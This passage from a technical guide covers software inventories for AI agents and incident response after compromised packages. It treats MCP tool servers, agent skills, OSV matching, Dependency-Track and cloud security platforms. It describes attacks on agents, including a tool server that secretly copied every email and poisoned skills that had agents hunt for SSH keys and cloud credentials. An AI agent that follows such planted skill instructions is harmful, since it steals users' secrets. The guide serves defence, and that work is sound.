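The team has marked the model's hash "unknown", as the G7 guidance advises when the author has no access to the file. `x-trust-boundary` shows that data leaves the company's control. The tool server has no version, so the team has recorded a hash of its tool list (names, descriptions and parameters) and when it read the list. The team should sort the list before hashing it, or a harmless change of order will change the hash. The system prompt would be another file entry with its own hash.

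### Services that change without a new version

The operator of mail-tools can replace its code without any change to this SBOM. The agent can read the tool list again at each connection, compare its hash with the recorded one and stop if they differ. This check detects a new tool or a rewritten description, but not a code change that leaves the tool list the same.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official public registry for MCP tool servers in August. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes were probably harmless edits to a description. More seriously, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a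 different host under the same name. An inventory should record the address as well as the registry name, because the name alone would not reveal such a move.

These figures cover only changes between published versions. A server can also change its behaviour without publishing a new version, and the registry won't record it, so the true rate must be higher. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools themselves and found that by their latest versions, servers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that were still valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0% between the first and twelfth weeks, so a list of remote servers needs regular checks even without an attack. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, rechecking only the servers that have changed before is not enough. The paper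 recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and also rechecking the whole list.

Remote servers can also have ordinary vulnerabilities. The German web host Mittwald offered a tool server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) recounts from the company's report that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read session tokens (temporary proof that a user has logged in) and compromised 56 customer projects. A customer's inventory could have shown which agents connected to Mittwald and what access they had, but not that the server was vulnerable, because customers had no version to compare with an advisory.

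### A tool server that copied every email

In September 2025, an attacker published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, a tool server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark was not involved. The attacker had copied the code from Postmark's official repository, according to Koi, the security company that found the attack. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server. Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 clean versions, although all of them seem to have appeared within about two days.

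An inventory that included tool servers would have been most useful after the discovery of the malware. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), an advisory from 26 September, lists the affected versions, so a team could have searched the inventory for them and found every agent that used one. But the malware had no CVE number, the usual identifier for a published vulnerability, so a search limited to CVEs would have missed it. A package SBOM would also have missed it if developers had started the server with `npx`, outside the project's own dependencies.

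Before the discovery, the inventory would have contained only one useful warning. An accurate "producer" field would have listed the npm account's owner rather than Postmark, provided somebody had checked instead of copying the name from the package. The file hash changed in version 1.0.16, but it changes in every release. The tool list could easily have stayed the same, because the extra line was in the code, not in a description. A recorded permission to send email would have shown what was at stake, but only the email logs could show which messages the attacker had received. If the attacker had offered the same server as a remote service, the inventory would have contained no malicious version to search for.

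Content hashes would have helped more in a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of agent skills. Attackers copied real skills under similar names, left them clean while installs accumulated, and later added instructions to search for SSH keys and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. A team that had recorded each skill's hash could have blocked the changed copy or found the agents that had loaded it. One family of these skills had over 1.7 million installs, though that figure counts downloads, not victims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but users still have to delete installed copies themselves, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports. Users therefore need to know where each skill is installed.

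Zenity (2026), which discovered the campaign, announced it together with a new scanning service, so it had a commercial interest in the attention. Independent evidence suggests that malicious skills exist but are rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 627, and traced more than half of the activity to a single actor. The true share is probably higher, because the study counted only skills whose harmful behaviour it had confirmed.

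### How well AI inventories work in tests

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's generator, which also scores completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every inventory had a name, version and PURL, but only 39.35% listed a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

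The generator probably caused some of the gaps. It found no intended use for any model, although many model pages on Hugging Face describe one. Several fields that were always empty, such as `autonomyType`, use names from SPDX's AI profile and have no standard place in the CycloneDX files the tool produces. The score is also of little use for judging incident response, because it doesn't count a hash of the weights, which would help a team looking for a tampered model more than a higher score would.

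In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) designed an inventory for agents that adds prompt hashes, tool permissions, credential scope, memory and points that need human approval, and links to ordinary SBOMs for the packages. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents, including CrewAI and AutoGPT, and found that seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. By their measure, the inventory made all the relevant categories of risk visible, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM. That result was almost certain in advance, because they chose both the risks and the fields needed to see them. Their comparison tool detected all 33 changes they made to the files, such as removing an approval step, but in practice it would miss any change that nobody had entered in the inventory.

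#### Adding evidence from running agents

An inventory alone cannot show whether an agent uses a vulnerable component in a way an attacker could exploit. In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, a peer-reviewed article from May 2026, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues combine inventories of packages, models, prompts and tools with records from the running system, such as network connections, tool calls and privileges. Their framework marks a flaw as affecting the system only if the inventory lists the vulnerable component and the records show every condition an exploit needs. It then writes the result as a signed VEX statement.

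The researchers tested the framework on about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real container images and public SBOMs and the rest synthetic. A machine-learning version reached an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.78 for matching SBOM entries to known flaws. Including the runtime evidence changed the verdict for 31% of the AI-specific items, for example because a network rule isolated a tool.

The researchers had no independent record of exploitable flaws in agents, so they used the framework's own rules as the correct answers. The F1 score therefore mostly measures how well the machine-learning version reproduced those rules, not how often the verdicts were right. The article also reports exactly the same F1 score, precision and recall for language models in what seems to be a separate test, and does not explain the match. The researchers present the results as evidence that the approach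 is feasible, not that it is accurate in real deployments.

When the researchers deleted some of the runtime records, the rules tended to return "not affected", which the article calls conservative. This tendency reduces false alarms, but it could make a vulnerable agent look safe when a monitor breaks. A team that adopts the method should record cases with missing records as "under investigation", a status that VEX already provides.

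## Finding every affected system after a library is compromised

After an attack on a library, a company needs a list of every image, machine and build job that received a malicious release, including those that no longer exist. Its SBOMs supply part of that list, and the rest has to come from lock files, logs and the machines themselves.

### The order of the search

1. Take from the advisory the package's PURL, the malicious versions, and the times when they appeared and disappeared.
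2. Search every stored SBOM for those versions, including the SBOMs of old builds.
3. From each match, follow the dependencies upward to the image, and then to the services that use it.
4. Search lock files, including earlier versions of them.
5. Search the registry proxy's logs for downloads.
6. Search build logs for installations.
7. Search laptops, and scan every image that has no SBOM.

Different people can work on these steps at the same time. If only one person is available, they should start with the proxy logs for a malicious release, because any machine listed there may already have had its credentials stolen. For a vulnerable release, they should start with the SBOMs, because the flaw matters mainly where the software is still in use.

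### Search terms from the advisory

For the November attack, SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) and Read between them give most of the terms that a search needs:

| | Version 1.26.1 | Version 1.26.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PURL | `pkg:pypi/agent-framework@1.26.1` | `pkg:pypi/agent-framework@1.26.2` |
| On PyPI (UTC) | 20:35 to 21:06 | 21:08 to 21:16 |
| Start of the wheel's SHA-256 hash | `d27fa344` | `3d20a8bc` |
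| Start-up file | `agent_framework_meta.pth` | `af_runtime_diag.pth` |
| File with the stealer | `agent_framework_meta/_telemetry.py` | `af_runtime_diag.py` |
| Name it gave in web requests | `af-runtime-diagnostics/1` | `runtime-diagnostics/1` |

The two file names in the table's first column distinguish 1.26.1 from the clean 1.26.0. The folder `agent_framework_meta` alone is not a warning sign, because both versions have it.

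The end times come from StepSecurity, as reported by the German site KIberblick in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026). Other accounts put the final removal as late as 21:30, so a search by time should run at least until then. Logs may use local time, so 20:35 UTC could appear as 21:35 in Berlin or 12:35 in Seattle.

If a log records version numbers, it is better to search it from 20:35 to the present, because a registry proxy or build cache may have kept a copy of the compromised version. The time window is for logs that show that a job installed `agent-framework` but not which version.

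A team may also need to search for more packages than the advisory lists. SafeDep found that an account called `vibiret`, created on the day of the attack, could publish `agent-framework` and five related packages. Four of the five install along with the framework, and core version 1.26.0 accepts any release of them below 2.0, so pinning `agent-framework` to 1.26.0 would not have kept out a malicious release of those four. SafeDep infers that this account uploaded the two bad releases, but neither PyPI nor Microsoft has published the log that would confirm it. None of the five packages had a new release by 18 November, and Microsoft later wrote that the attack had affected only the meta-package. On the first day, though, a cautious team would have included all five in its search and repeated the search later.

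JFrog's *Shai-Hulud* describes a campaign that hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, so a search tool should accept a list of packages rather than one name at a time.

### OSV records

An OSV record gives search terms in a form that programs can match. The record for the LiteLLM attack, which Schaumann (2026) reproduces in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, gives the PURL `pkg:pypi/litellm` and the first and last affected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Its identifier is PYSEC-2026-2, and it has an alias, MAL-2026-2144, from OpenSSF's list of malicious packages. It is worth searching for both identifiers because a scanner may import only one of the lists they come from.

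This record appeared at 16:15 UTC on 24 March, about three hours after PyPI had quarantined the releases. Anyone who began searching earlier had to get the affected version numbers from the public GitHub issue or security companies' posts. The record also describes the malicious code as running when a program imports any module from the package, which is slightly wrong because version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started. A team that searched only for programs that import LiteLLM would have missed affected machines.

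Records can change after publication. OSV published its record for the tampered pyphetools release on 6 June and revised it on 8 July to add a report from Amazon's Inspector scanner. That revision did not change the list of affected versions, but another could add one, so a team should repeat its search whenever the record's `modified` date changes. The pyphetools record also contains hashes of the malicious wheel, which a team can compare with those of the files in its proxy's store.

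#### Matching a version

In the *Open Source Vulnerability format*, an affected package can have version ranges, a plain list of versions, or both. A range is a series of events, and a program checks a version by going through them from oldest to newest:

```
affected = no
introduced A:     if version >= A, affected = yes
fixed B:          if version >= B, affected = no
last_affected C:  if version >  C, affected = no
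```

A release counts as affected if it falls within a range or appears in the list. LiteLLM's range includes 1.82.8 but not 1.82.6 or 1.83.0. The first event marks 1.83.0 as affected, but the second reverses that.

Tools make mistakes when they read only the version list or only the version range. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026), the record for Microsoft's durabletask, has a list but no range. OSV's *MAL-2026-3149* (2026), the record for an npm package called agents-a365-runtime, lists a single version, but its range starts at 0 and has no end. In *question*, DmitriyLewen asks how to read a record for a Microsoft .NET package whose list covers far fewer versions than its range.

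| Package | A tool that reads only ranges | A tool that reads only the list |
|---|---|---|
| litellm | Correct | Correct |
| durabletask | Misses all three malicious releases | Correct |
| agents-a365-runtime | Flags every version | Flags only 1.3.8 |
| Microsoft.Build.Tasks.Core | Flags 17.13.9 and everything after it until the fix in 17.14.8 | Flags only 17.13.9 |

For a malicious package, the broader interpretation is safer at first because someone can check a few extra matches within minutes, while a missed match leaves stolen keys in use.

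A tool can also ignore a type of event. The checker that the Go programming language uses for its own database handles only `introduced` and `fixed` events, which are presumably all it needs there. A tool that reused this code on LiteLLM's record would miss the event that ends the affected range and flag version 1.83.0, which is clean. Comparing versions as text causes similar errors, because "0.9.9" then sorts after "0.9.120".

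#### Matching a name

Searching by name alone returns the wrong packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026) describes a malicious npm package from April called `agent-framework-web`, which is a different package from Microsoft's. A search for "agent-framework" also returns `agent-framework-core` and the connectors, which are all clean. Searching by the full PURL avoids both problems.

Older vulnerability databases use a different identifier, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). According to Dependency-Track's documentation, a CPE contains a vendor name from an official dictionary, followed by the product, version and other fields. CPEs suit operating systems and commercial products but are poor for finding a malicious release, because it may be on PyPI for less than an hour and never be assigned a CPE.

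### Searching the stored SBOMs

A team that keeps its SBOMs as CycloneDX files in a folder can search them with jq, a common command-line tool for filtering JSON:

```sh
jq -r '
  .metadata.component as $image
  | .. | objects
  | select((.purl // "")
      | test("^pkg:pypi/agent[-_]framework@1[.]26[.][12]($|[?#])"))
  | [input_filename, $image.name, $image.hashes[0].content, .purl]
  | @tsv
' sboms/*.json
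```

The query checks every component at any depth, keeps those whose PURL identifies one of the two malicious releases, and prints the SBOM's file name, the image's name and hash, and the matching PURL. The pattern accepts an underscore or a hyphen because some tools copy the spelling from the wheel's file name. The last part of the pattern prevents it from matching a version such as 1.26.10.

An empty result shows that an image is unaffected only if its SBOM is complete and has exact versions. The tests described earlier found that many generators leave out versions or PURLs, so a second search should look for any component called `agent-framework` that lacks a version or a PURL. Somebody should then inspect the contents of those images. SPDX stores PURLs in a different field, so files in that format need their own query.

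#### Dependency-Track

For more than a few hundred SBOMs, a database is more practical. OWASP's Dependency-Track is a free server that imports CycloneDX SBOMs, stores their components and regularly compares them with vulnerability databases. It can therefore flag an old image when a new advisory appears, without anyone uploading the SBOM again. Users can also search all projects for one component, which is useful before any advisory exists.

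In Dependency-Track, uploading a new SBOM to the same project and version replaces the old list of components, so a team that labels every build "latest" loses its history. Each build needs its own version, such as the image's digest. The component search can also be strict. In the forum thread *Wildcard Component Search?*, a user reported that a PURL search worked only if the beginning was exactly right, but later found a workaround. Someone who types just "agent-framework" could see no results and wrongly conclude that the company is safe.

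A team can test whether the server detects malicious releases by uploading a made-up SBOM that lists LiteLLM 1.82.8 and checking for an alert. The test is harmless because the SBOM is only text.

#### Following dependencies upward with GUAC

A program searches the `dependencies` list of a CycloneDX file for every component that depends on the compromised package, then for every component that depends on those, until it reaches the image. In the earlier example, the search would lead from a malicious msgspec release to `agent-framework-core` and then to `support-agent`. Deployment records then show which services run that image and who is responsible for them.

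The dependency path shows which requirement the developers have to change, and it can be long. When Google's Open Source Insights team studied Log4Shell in December 2021, Log4j was more than one level down the dependency tree for over 80% of the affected Java packages.

Tracing a dependency is harder when the path crosses from one SBOM to another. For example, 30 of a company's products may use an internal library that has its own SBOM, and a match in that SBOM has to lead to all 30 products. GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), an open-source project under OpenSSF, is designed to make these connections by joining SPDX and CycloneDX files, build provenance and OSV data into one graph. A user can mark a package version as bad and look up which artefacts depend on it.

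GUAC can join two SBOMs only if they identify the shared library in the same way. If one uses a PURL and the other only an informal name, the graph doesn't connect them and the search stops at the library. Dependency-Track is simpler to run and probably enough for a company whose SBOMs each describe a whole image. GUAC is more useful to companies with many shared internal libraries.

### Lock files and logs

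The current lock file may be clean even though an earlier version contained the malicious release. For example, somebody may have refreshed it at 20:50 and reverted the change an hour later. Git can list every commit that added or removed a given piece of text, on any branch. The search should include unmerged branches, because build runners usually test those too. Investigators can then use each match to find the jobs and people that installed from that version of the file.

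Many projects keep the output of `pip freeze` instead of a lock file. PyPI points out that this output is not a lock file, because it records versions without hashes. It is still useful for finding affected systems, since that mainly requires the versions.

A registry proxy records which machine downloaded which file and when, which is usually the best evidence about short-lived machines. A request for a metadata file alone does not show that a machine installed the release, because pip may fetch that file just to work out dependencies. Build runners often share or reuse network addresses, so the team has to match each address and time with a job. The proxy's list may also miss affected runners, because a runner that takes the package from a shared cache may not contact the proxy.

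Build logs fill some of these gaps. pip normally ends an installation with a line that lists each package and version. That line spells the package's name with a hyphen, but the download line shows the wheel's file name, which has an underscore, so the search should cover both spellings. A build that reused a cached layer prints neither line, so the team has to find the earlier build that created the layer. Logs may be the only remaining evidence of a short-lived build, and they expire. GitHub keeps workflow logs for 90 days by default, so those from 17 November will disappear in mid-February 2027 unless someone saves them.

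Outbound network logs can confirm a theft but cannot rule one out. HackerNoon (2026) treats any traffic to the two domains from the LiteLLM attack as a confirmed breach, which is reasonable because the attackers controlled both. The November stealer, however, sent its data to a public service that developers also use for legitimate work. Encryption hides the full address and the program's name from most firewalls, so a connection to that service during the attack is worth investigating but does not prove theft.

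### Laptops and images without SBOMs

Asking developers whether they use a library is not enough, because they may have it installed without knowing. According to JFrog's *Supply chain attackers are coming for your agents*, the LiteLLM attack came to light on the machine of a researcher who had never chosen to install the library. It was installed because a plug-in for the code editor Cursor, a tool server, needed it. A laptop can also have dozens of virtual environments, each with its own packages, and it may have been outside the company's network and proxy when the library was installed.

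The search should look for files without starting Python. HackerNoon suggests running `pip show` first, but that would run the stealer again in an environment with one of the start-up files. KBY Technologies reports that JFrog gave the same warning about `pip uninstall`. `pip show` also checks only the environment it runs in. The operating system's file search or the company's device-management tool can look for the `.pth` files and for the folders in which pip records an installed version, such as `agent_framework-1.26.1.dist-info`. The search should cover the whole disk, including the pip and uv caches.

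If an image has no SBOM, a team can generate one from the finished image or search the files directly. Container images consist of layers, each recording changes to the one below. HackerNoon warns that a later layer may have deleted a package, so that it is missing from the final file system. The stealer would still have run during the build, so the scanner has to read every layer. Scanning the layers can still miss packages, because many recipes install them in a temporary build image and copy only selected files into the final one. In that case, only the build logs can show what the temporary image contained.

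### A worked example

The following company and its numbers are invented. It has 600 container images and SBOMs for 540 of them. On the morning of 18 November, its security team starts searching for `agent-framework` 1.26.1 and 1.26.2.

The SBOM search finds one affected image, a customer-support agent that a build runner created at 20:50 UTC the previous evening. Deployment records show that it has been running overnight. At this point, the team could easily report only one affected system.

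The proxy logs show that seven machines installed a malicious release:

| Machines | What they were doing | Led to by the SBOM search? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 build runner | Building the customer-support image | Yes, through the image |
| 5 build runners | Testing proposed changes, after which the cloud platform deleted them | No |
| 1 laptop | Running a developer's experiment | No |

The SBOM search leads to only one of the seven machines on which the stealer may have run. The SBOMs were correct, but the five test jobs produced no images to make one from, and nobody makes an SBOM for an experiment on a laptop.

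The five runners no longer exist, but the credentials they held still do, so the team uses the job records to find out which secrets each runner could read. It also searches every laptop for the start-up files, in case someone installed the package directly from PyPI, and finds them only on the laptop it already knew about.

The SBOM search covered only 90% of the images. The other 60 have no SBOMs, so the team scans all of them, including their lower layers, and finds no compromised copies of the library. The final list of affected systems contains one image, the workloads that ran from it, and seven machines.

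Suppose the company had started its search a day later, after a routine rebuild of the customer-support agent. PyPI was offering 1.26.0 again by then, so the new image and its SBOM would have been clean. If the new SBOM had replaced the old one, the search would have found no affected images, although the agent had run with the stealer for a night. An SBOM is good evidence of what is in the build it describes, but logs are better evidence of what ran briefly.

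### VEX statements

Customers of an affected supplier have to ask the same questions about software they did not build. A supplier can answer in a VEX statement, which names a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. "Not affected" normally comes with a reason, such as that the product does not contain the component or never runs the vulnerable code. The customer's scanner can read the statement and hide alerts about vulnerabilities that do not affect the product. CISA mentions VEX together with the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format for full security advisories that can also carry VEX statements.

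A supplier's statement that its product is not affected works well for vulnerable releases. For example, the LangChain serialization flaw does harm only if an application loads untrusted saved data. A supplier whose product includes the vulnerable version but never saves or loads such objects can truthfully say it is not affected, because the vulnerable code never runs. Customers can then wait for the next regular update instead of patching immediately.

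The same reason is wrong for `agent-framework` 1.26.1, because its stealer could run without the application calling it. Only a product that never contained this release can correctly be marked "not affected".

LiteLLM 1.82.7 is a less clear case because its malicious code ran only when something loaded the gateway file. Even if a supplier's product never loaded that file, a test, script or command might have done so since the installation, and replacing the keys is usually easier than proving that none did.

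"Fixed" can also mislead. It means the new version of the product no longer contains the malicious release, but the attacker still has any data stolen from the old version. The supplier should therefore mark each product version that contained the release as affected and tell customers which credentials to replace.

VEX also doesn't cover compromises of the supplier's own systems. If the invented company sold software, it could truthfully describe most of its products as not affected, even though five of its build runners had run the stealer. If one of those runners held a key for publishing releases, customers could be at risk from the next version. Customers should ask the supplier separately whether the malicious release ran anywhere in its build systems.

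### How much time SBOMs save

The best-known figure from Log4Shell comes from the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the response. It reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding. This figure doesn't show how much time software bills of materials (SBOMs) would have saved, because it includes much more than searching for affected systems and the board had no similar department with good SBOMs for comparison. Still, the total is large enough that a faster search could save a lot of time.

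Evidence from 2026 is not much better. In its July guidance, CISA says that SBOMs make the response significantly faster, but gives no figure. SafeDep reports that it flagged version 1.26.1 after 22 minutes and 1.26.2 after four, but these are times for recognising malware on PyPI, not for finding it inside a company. Aikido told its customers that the two releases would appear as critical issues in its product, and advised them to start a scan by hand because the product otherwise rescans only once a night. No published study seems to have compared how long similar companies with and without SBOMs needed to find every affected system.

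If scanning one image takes two minutes, the invented company would need 20 hours to scan all 600 images one after another. With SBOMs for 540 of them, it would need a few minutes to query the SBOMs and two hours to scan the other 60 images. Running ten scans at once would cut the 20 hours to two hours, and the two hours to 12 minutes. The SBOMs would not reduce the time the team spent on the proxy logs, the vanished runners and the laptops.

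SBOMs probably save the most time with a flaw like Log4Shell, where the main question is which running software contains a component. They save less with a malicious release that was available for 40 minutes, because much of the search then concerns machines that never had an SBOM. A company can measure its own saving by timing an exercise until it has identified the last affected machine, and recording how much of that time the SBOM query took.

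## Connecting the inventory to a cloud-native application protection platform

The invented company's SBOM search found one affected image, a customer-support agent. An SBOM doesn't record how many copies of an image are running, whether outsiders can reach them or which secrets they can read. A team can look these up by hand in its cloud accounts or use a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), which collects them regularly and links them to the list of packages.

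### What a CNAPP combines

A CNAPP brings together four kinds of security tool that vendors used to sell separately:

| Part | What it examines | What it could show about the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code and image scanning | Repositories, lock files, container images | The image contains `agent-framework` 1.26.1 |
| Cloud configuration | Networks, storage, clusters | A service that runs the image accepts traffic from the internet |
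| Identity permissions | Accounts, roles and what each may do | A service that runs the image may read a secret store |
| Runtime monitoring | Processes and network connections on running workloads | Python started a background process that contacted an unfamiliar address |

Vendors often license the parts of a CNAPP separately, so a buyer should check which ones a quoted price includes. For example, Palo Alto Networks' CNAPP, Cortex Cloud, lets customers export the SBOM of a running workload only if they have its runtime licence, according to the company's *SBOM*.

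The platform's parts are most useful together. An image scanner may report a flaw in 50 images and a configuration check may list 20 services open to the internet, but a team under pressure needs to know which of those services run a flawed image.

### Disk snapshots and sensors

A CNAPP can read a virtual machine's files without installing anything on it. The platform has the cloud provider copy the machine's disks, examines this copy, or snapshot, elsewhere and then deletes it. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud typically keeps the snapshot for a few minutes, and the scan does not affect the machine. The alternative is a sensor, a program that runs on the machine. Vendors usually call a sensor an "agent" and snapshot scanning "agentless", but neither term refers to AI agents.

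AWS's *Scanning Amazon EC2 instances with Amazon Inspector* describes both methods for the same vulnerability scanner, which makes them easy to compare:

| | Disk snapshot | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every 24 hours, with an hourly check for new machines | Every 30 minutes by default, and when someone installs software on Linux |
| Folders searched on Linux | All available paths | Default paths and any the team adds |
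| Machines covered | Up to seven disk volumes, 1,200 GB in total | Machines that AWS's management service controls |

A Python environment in an unusual folder could therefore appear in a snapshot scan but not in a sensor scan of the same machine. Neither method searches `/var/lib/docker`, where Docker keeps containers' files, so a clean result for a machine does not cover its containers, which need an image scan. The AWS page gives two different default modes for new accounts, so a team should check which one is on.

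Both methods can miss short-lived machines. Suppose each of the company's five deleted build runners existed for ten minutes. A scanner that checks for new machines once an hour would have about a one-in-six chance of finding each runner, and could examine it only if the runner lasted until its disk had been copied. Redmondmag's *Agentless Virtual Machine Malware Scanning* (2024) quotes Microsoft as recommending snapshot scanning for "temporary workloads". That recommendation suits a test server that runs for a week, but not a ten-minute build job.

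A sensor built into the runner's base image starts with the machine and can send its records elsewhere before the machine disappears. A sensor that records what processes do might have caught the November stealer reading other processes' environment variables. But a sensor covers only the machines it is installed on, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. GitHub-hosted build runners are outside the company's cloud account, so the build job itself has to start the sensor there.

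Most companies can reasonably scan snapshots of everything and install sensors on build runners and on workloads that hold valuable credentials.

### Sending build results to the platform

The whole integration takes six steps:

1. In the build, generate an SBOM of the finished image and save the results of static analysis.
2. Upload both, with the image's digest, the repository and the commit.
3. Match the digest to running containers.
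4. Add each container's owner, internet exposure and permissions.
5. Compare the stored packages with new advisories and alert the owners.
6. Refuse to start affected images.

Most analysers can save their results in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a standard from the industry body OASIS. The Semgrep rule shown earlier, which flags model output that reaches `eval()`, would produce something like this:

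```json
{
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [{
    "tool": { "driver": {
      "name": "Semgrep",
      "rules": [{ "id": "model-output-to-eval" }]
    }},
    "results": [{
      "ruleId": "model-output-to-eval",
      "level": "error",
      "message": { "text": "Model output reaches eval()" },
      "locations": [{ "physicalLocation": {
        "artifactLocation": { "uri": "src/answer.py" },
        "region": { "startLine": 3 }
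      }}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The result identifies a file and a line but no image, because the analyser examined source code. Cortex Cloud therefore requires each upload to name a repository, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Technical requirements and SARIF specifications* (2025). Cortex Cloud rejects files over 10 MB and converts the levels "error" and "none" to high severity, "warning" to medium and "note" to low. An analyser that uses "none" for harmless remarks could therefore send the team many needless high-severity alerts.

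#### Which formats the products accept

SBOMs are harder to import than findings. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Ingest third-party SCA data*, Cortex Cloud accepts dependency findings from Semgrep, Snyk and Checkmarx, but only its own scanner produces SBOMs on the platform. The company's *Ingest third party data sources* adds that the imported findings cover only CVEs, so an alert about malware that has no CVE number, such as `postmark-mcp`, would probably not be imported.

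Microsoft's command-line scanner generates its own SBOM of an image and flags malicious packages. When it runs in a build pipeline, it uploads its results to Defender for Cloud, which combines them with information such as internet exposure. Amazon Inspector does only part of a CNAPP's work, but according to AWS it can scan an outside SBOM of up to 2,000 components in CycloneDX 1.5 format. Inspector exports its own SBOMs in CycloneDX 1.4 (AWS, *Exporting SBOMs with Amazon Inspector*), so users would have to convert them before scanning them with Inspector again.

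A team can also build something similar from open-source tools. Trivy Operator scans the containers in a Kubernetes cluster whenever a new pod (a group of containers that run together) appears, and sbom operator sends SBOMs of the cluster's images to Dependency-Track. Cartography builds a graph of a company's cloud assets and can load Trivy's results into it, as its *Trivy Configuration* describes. Dependency-Track's *File Formats* lists CycloneDX as the only format for uploading SBOMs, so a team has to convert a supplier's SPDX file before uploading it.

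| Product | Imports | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| Defender for Cloud | Results from its own command-line scanner | SARIF, CycloneDX 1.4 to 1.6, SPDX 2.3 |
| Cortex Cloud | SARIF 2.1.0, dependency findings from three vendors | For a repository, CycloneDX 1.4 to 1.6 and SPDX 2.3; for a running workload, CycloneDX 1.4 and SPDX |
| Amazon Inspector | CycloneDX 1.5 | CycloneDX 1.4, SPDX 2.3 |
| Wiz | – | CycloneDX, SPDX, findings as CSV |
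| Dependency-Track | CycloneDX, all versions | CycloneDX (including VEX), findings in its own JSON format |
| Cartography | Trivy's JSON, inventories of AI components | – |

A dash marks a detail without a firm source. The information on repository exports comes from Palo Alto Networks' *SBOM Management*. The Wiz row is based on Wiz's *Guide to Standard SBOM Formats* and DefectDojo's *Wiz Scanner Parser*, which explains how to load Wiz findings into DefectDojo, an open-source program for tracking them.

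CycloneDX 1.4 has no component type for machine-learning models and no `lifecycles` field; version 1.5 added both. A 1.4 export would therefore lose the support agent's model entry and the record of how the SBOM was made. The team should keep the original from the build, in Dependency-Track or next to the image, and use the platform's export to check it.

### Joining packages to workloads by digest

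The image digest connects the package inventory to the running system:

```
SBOM                  image digest → packages
Kubernetes cluster    image digest → containers → service
Cloud accounts        service → internet exposure, permissions
Deployment records    service → owner
```

This join takes time on some platforms. According to AWS's *Scanning Amazon Elastic Container Registry container images with Amazon Inspector*, Inspector can take up to 36 hours to show where a new image is running, and then updates the information once a day. The affected image dates from 20:50 UTC on 17 November, so its running copies might not have appeared until 08:50 on 19 November. On the morning of the search, the company could have seen a count of zero and concluded that nobody had deployed the image.

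It is safer to ask each cluster directly. This command lists every container that runs a given image:

```sh
kubectl get pods --all-namespaces -o json |
jq -r --arg digest "sha256:e71b...c380" '
  .items[]
  | .metadata as $pod
  | (.status.initContainerStatuses[]?, .status.containerStatuses[]?)
  | select(.imageID | endswith($digest))
  | [$pod.namespace, $pod.name, .name]
  | @tsv'
```

The digest is shortened here, but the real command needs the full digest. The result covers only the pods that exist in one cluster when the command runs, so it omits containers that ran overnight and have since been removed.

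The platform must also trace the image back to its source code to find the developers responsible and to connect the SARIF results. Microsoft lets a team do this by connecting its GitHub or Azure DevOps account, adding labels to the image during the build, or using GitHub's signed build attestations. The connection can take up to four hours to appear, and Microsoft does not generally support images built and uploaded by hand. GitHub's *Code-to-cloud risk visibility with Microsoft Defender for Cloud is now generally available* (2026) describes the same link from the developers' side, where it adds runtime information to security alerts.

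### Deciding what to deal with first

The invented company's cluster query finds 14 containers in three services. The platform adds their exposure and permissions:

| Service | Containers | Reachable from the internet | Can read the secret store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | 8 | Yes | No |
| Email replies | 4 | No | Yes |
| Staff help desk | 2 | No | No |

The email service should come first, because the stealer in `agent-framework` 1.26.1 could have used the service's identity to request access to the secret store. That would put every secret the service can read at risk, including those that other systems use. The website chat would come first if the release were merely vulnerable, because an attacker has to reach a flaw to exploit it, but the stealer started by itself and needed only an outgoing connection.

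The website chat is next, partly because someone could use a stolen key for it from anywhere on the internet. The staff help desk comes last.

A platform's automatic ranking might put these services in the wrong order. Cortex Cloud bases its urgency rating partly on whether code is deployed and exposed to the internet, which suits accidental flaws better than malicious releases. For a malicious release, the team should rank the services by what each workload could read, and check whether a firewall blocked its outgoing connections.

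All 14 containers still count as compromised. They run the same image, so the stealer started with Python in each of them, and even the staff help desk has a model key that the stealer could have taken. The context affects only the order in which the team deals with them. The seven machines from the proxy logs also belong in this order, although the platform may not list them. A build runner that held a key for publishing software could well be more urgent than any of the three services.

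### Alerts on new advisories

After the first search, the platform should keep comparing stored inventories with new advisories. If continuous scanning is on, Amazon Inspector rescans an image when AWS adds a relevant CVE to Inspector's database. By default, Inspector monitors only images that someone pushed or used within the last 14 days, so an image that last ran a month ago may produce no alert. For accounts created before 16 May 2025, the default is 90 days from the last push or pull.

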